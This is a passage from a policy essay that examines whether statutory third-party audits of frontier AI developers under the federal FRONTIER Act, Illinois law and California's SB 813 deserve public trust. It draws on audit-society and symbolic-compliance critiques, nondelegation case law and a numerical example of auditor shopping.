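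People who doubt an IVO's report would also find it hard to check or contest, because they would have only a redacted text and could not test the model if it was unreleased. The developer, which has the strongest interest in a softer verdict, would have the best opportunity to argue for one, because it can reply to every recommendation and the IVO must then give a signed opinion on the reply. The bill requires the Under Secretary to invite public comment on regulations, but it does not require public comment on the testing plan that each IVO submits to get its licence, or require that plan to be published.

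Readers do not need to check a report themselves, though. Few people can assess a trial of a new drug, but they have some reason to trust the result if rival scientists could find a mistake and would gain from exposing it. An IVO's findings could be checked in a similar way, because the Under Secretary may order another assessment to reproduce a finding. The bill does not require these checks or require officials to publish the results. Illinois does not assign anyone to repeat an audit.

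Even if the first three statements were true, the conclusion would not follow. An auditor could have a statutory duty to report, answer to officials, publish everything it found and still use a bad test. The argument also needs the premise that the auditor is competent, which no reporting duty can establish.

The word "accept" is also ambiguous. People can accept a court's ruling as settling a dispute even if they think the judge was wrong, because the court has authority to decide. They accept a laboratory's result only if they believe it. An IVO's report binds nobody, so people will accept most of its conclusions only if they believe them. A vote in Congress is not evidence for a conclusion such as that a filter blocks dangerous requests.

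The IVO's final verdict is an exception, because skill in testing does not qualify an auditor to decide how much danger a company may impose on other people. A decision on that question by an accountable public body would give people some reason to accept the verdict. The duty to report therefore gives people reason to believe that an auditor has disclosed what it found. They need evidence of its competence before they believe that the finding is correct, and a publicly chosen standard before they accept the verdict.

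### Four cases

#### The same report under a contract and under a statute

Suppose an auditor finds a developer's safeguards adequate and would write the same report under a contract or a statute. Readers can have more reason to accept the statutory report, even though the evidence is the same, because they know the law would also have required the auditor to report inadequate safeguards.

Suppose 30 of 100 developers have inadequate safeguards. A careful auditor approves 63 of the 70 adequate developers and six of the 30 inadequate ones, so about 9 per cent of the approved developers have inadequate safeguards. If each developer can instead quietly hire up to three equally careful auditors under contract and publish only a favourable report, and the auditors' mistakes are independent, nearly 15 of the 30 inadequate developers will obtain at least one approval, as will virtually all of the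 adequate ones. About 17 per cent of the approved developers then have inadequate safeguards, even though no auditor has been careless or dishonest.

The advantage of a legal duty to send every report to the government is that it makes shopping for a favourable report much harder to hide, because an official would already have the unfavourable ones. A contract can achieve nearly the same if the developer publicly commits in advance to using one auditor and publishing the report whatever the result.

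#### An auditor without access

An auditor that must report but cannot see the evidence can still report that it was refused access. Readers have good reason to accept a statement such as "We asked for the test logs on 3 March and did not receive them", because the auditor witnessed the refusal. They would not have the same reason to accept its conclusions about the safeguards.

An IVO would have to disclose a material refusal, so its reporting duty would be useful even when the assessment failed. The Illinois General Assembly did not expressly require this, so an auditor there could have full legal authority and still reach a favourable conclusion on very little evidence. That authority would make the conclusion more misleading, because readers would assume that an auditor with a legal right to the evidence had seen it.

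#### An honest auditor and an industry standard

If an auditor checks a developer against a standard that developers wrote and truthfully reports that the developer complied, readers should believe the report. Many will also infer that the developer's models are safe, but they have much less reason to believe that.

Engineers who build a system often know best how it fails, so standards written by industry are not always weak, but the people who bear the risk have no part in writing them. Illinois audits have the same problem because they are based mostly on the developer's own framework. That framework must describe how the developer takes account of national and international standards, and this requirement may help once good standards exist.

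An earlier draft of the federal legislation gave the standard a clearer public source. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, CAISI (the Commerce Department's AI testing centre) would have decided the level of acceptable risk with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. The bill introduced in July leaves much of that decision to IVOs and the Under Secretary. Even under the draft, officials facing political pressure might have chosen a bad standard.

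California may offer another route. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 813*, written before the bill became law, describes a state commission on AI standards and safety and a type of audit that assesses a model against an "advanced safety standard". If the commission sets that standard after hearing from people outside the industry, an honest audit against it would support a stronger conclusion than an audit against a company's own promises.

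A reader commenting on Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, suggests that in the meantime auditors could look for records of what a developer gave up for safety, such as a profitable capability it chose not to build. A company cannot produce such records just by writing easier rules, because it can comply with those without giving anything up. The commenter concedes that companies could game this evidence too. It would be a useful addition to an audit but could not replace a proper standard.

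#### An accurate report that only an agency reads

In the last case, an IVO finds that its earlier approval no longer holds and sends the Under Secretary an accurate supplemental report. Officials press the developer to repair the safeguard, and it does. The public never hears about this because supplemental reports can stay secret.

On Scharpf's test of results, the system has worked. The officials also had good reason to accept the report, since they could question the IVO and read its evidence. But the public never heard the report's conclusion, so it cannot accept it and has to trust the agency instead. It also cannot tell whether the agency acted on the warning successfully or never read it.

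It may be sensible to keep the warning secret until the developer has fixed the problem. The agency could then publish the date of the warning, the general nature of the problem and whether the IVO considered the fix adequate. A few such notices would give the public more reason to trust IVOs than many favourable reports would, because they would show an auditor changing its mind against its client's interests.

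### Audits as rituals of comfort

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, gave the best-known general argument against relying on audits in *The Audit Society* (1997). Audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, and Power doubted that they made these organisations much better. He argued that auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control instead of its actual work, because control systems leave tidy records. Organisations then reorganise to be easy to audit. The audit reassures people whether or not the work has improved, and when something goes wrong, the usual response is to demand more audits.

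The Illinois audit, with its detailed assessment of internal controls, is vulnerable to this criticism. An auditor could write a long report on committee minutes and job descriptions without testing a model, and the law would not clearly require more. If a model later caused a disaster, legislators might well respond by asking for longer reports.

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act answers Power's criticism better, chiefly because it requires an IVO to withdraw a favourable finding that no longer holds. An audit that served only to reassure people would not include that duty. But the bill does not require a favourable report to state the IVO's confidence or when the finding expires, so people can still be reassured by an old approval.

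Evidence from other fields suggests that the failure Power described is common but not inevitable. Reformed audits in Gujarat led factories to cut their pollution. Nearly all the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act reached unfavourable or qualified conclusions, which would have offered readers little reassurance.

Proposals to make audits easier to read could bring the problem back. Langenbucher suggests publishing auditors' methods and also giving each system a compact certificate or score. Most people would look only at the score, and would learn that someone had checked the system but not what they had checked. A certificate that also included its date, its scope and the auditor's level of assurance would be only slightly longer and much harder to misread.

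### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a related danger, in which companies gradually shape the meaning of the law that is supposed to govern them. She studied American employers after the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination but gave little detail on how to comply. Employers responded by setting up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, some of which helped and some of which changed little. Over time, judges came to treat the existence of these structures as evidence of compliance, often without looking closely at whether they worked.

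The same could happen with frontier AI. Developers have to interpret vague terms such as "substantially complied" and "best practices", and they will probably respond with safety committees, risk registers and approval forms. The first auditors will have no settled standard, so they will compare developers with one another. They may then treat whatever the largest companies already do as best practice for every developer, and prosecutors and courts may adopt that standard from the auditors.

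A weak interpretation in one state could spread to others. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the laws of California, New York and Illinois share nearly identical definitions and requirements, and that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard. A company that helps choose the legal text and then supplies the first examples of compliance influences both the law's wording and its interpretation, though a company's support does not in itself make a law bad. The IVO model has a more independent origin, since Fathom, which developed it, accepts no corporate donations.

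The federal bill contains a partial defence. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for frameworks through a public procedure and review them every year, so a public official could declare a safety committee inadequate if it lacks the power to stop a release. However, the Under Secretary must also take existing best practices into account when setting assessment requirements, so industry habits could also influence the standards that way. Illinois relies on its legislature. The state agency can recommend changes to the law in its yearly report, but the law gives it no express power to decide what a good framework contains.

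California has guarded against the last step in Edelman's account, at least on paper, because an audit under SB 813 is not conclusive in court. Judges will have to consider whether the safeguards worked, not just whether someone audited them.

### Public power in private hands

A different objection is that a democracy should not let private organisations do the work of public officials. American courts have considered this since 1936, when the Supreme Court decided *Carter v. Carter Coal*. Congress had allowed a majority of coal producers and miners to set binding working hours and wages for the rest of the industry. The Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave some private businesses power over others whose interests might conflict with theirs.

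Congress revised the scheme, and in 1940 the Court upheld it in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*. Industry boards could now propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The resulting principle is that a private body may help the government as long as a public official keeps control.

Courts still disagree about how much control a government agency must have over a private body that helps it regulate. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against a private horse racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules. Congress then gave the Commission that power. In 2024 the same court accepted the rule-making but objected to the authority's power to enforce the rules, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider. That same year, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court upheld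 a telecommunications fund that a private corporation helps to run, because the federal regulator makes the final decisions.

By this measure the FRONTIER Act looks fairly safe. An IVO could not write binding rules, fine a developer or suspend a model, and a public official would approve its methods. Illinois's auditors have even less power. (Delegation by a state also depends on that state's own constitution.)

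The drawback of the bill's legally safe design is that a developer can decline an IVO's recommendations without breaking the law. Legislators who wanted to change this could let the Under Secretary review a recommendation, hear the developer's objections and then adopt it as an order. A public official would then be responsible for the decision. Simply making the recommendations binding would be legally riskier, because it would move the bill closer to the scheme in *Carter*.

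The political objection is harder to answer than the legal one. An IVO without formal power may still decide matters in practice if the officials above it lack the staff or knowledge to disagree. Leicht argues for private evaluators partly because government lacks this expertise. He also thinks they are less intrusive than officials would be, because they put some distance between the state and the daily work of important companies. Yet he accepts that evaluators will have blind spots and need public oversight, so the government will have to build some expertise of its own if officials are to do more than repeat what an IVO tells them.

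### Credibility the developer has not earned

People may have too little reason to trust an auditor, but they may also trust it too much, which gives the developer credibility it has not earned. The earlier example of 100 developers, 30 of them with inadequate safeguards, shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a lenient auditor approves 24 of the 30 inadequate developers, along with the same 63 adequate ones.

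| What the reader learns | Chance that the safeguards are inadequate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 per cent |
| A careful auditor approved them | 9 per cent |
| One of up to three careful auditors approved them | 17 per cent |
| A lenient auditor approved them | 28 per cent |

The lenient auditor's approval is almost worthless, but it does no harm to a reader who knows that the auditor is lenient. A reader who thinks the auditor is careful will put the danger at 9 per cent when it is 28. If a hospital makes this mistake and will use a model only if that figure is below 10 per cent, it will accept a developer that it would have refused without the audit.

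Legal status makes this mistake more likely. A licence or state designation shows customers that the government has vetted the auditor, and some will assume that it has also vetted the developer. California's schemes could have this effect. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney presents SB 813 as proof that the state is "taking the lead on assessing AI's safety risks", although private organisations will do the assessing. CIO Dive describes the companion law, AB 1405, as a registry with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, but a registered auditor may meet all of those standards and still use a weak test.

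Developers will also write the part of the audit that most people read. In Illinois and under both tiers of the federal bill, the developer, not the auditor, publishes the "high-level summary" of the findings. A company could open with 12 areas where it did well and leave a failed safeguard to the last line, without saying anything false.

The Illinois law offers some protection against this. It prohibits large developers from making materially misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks or their management of catastrophic risk, so a summary or advertisement that reported "substantially complied" as "proven safe" could lead to a fine. The federal bill's rule against false impressions covers only the transparency reports that developers publish with new models. A developer that oversold its audit in a press release would not break that rule, though it might still face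 action from the Federal Trade Commission. The drafters could extend the rule to every public statement about an audit and have the auditor write the summary.
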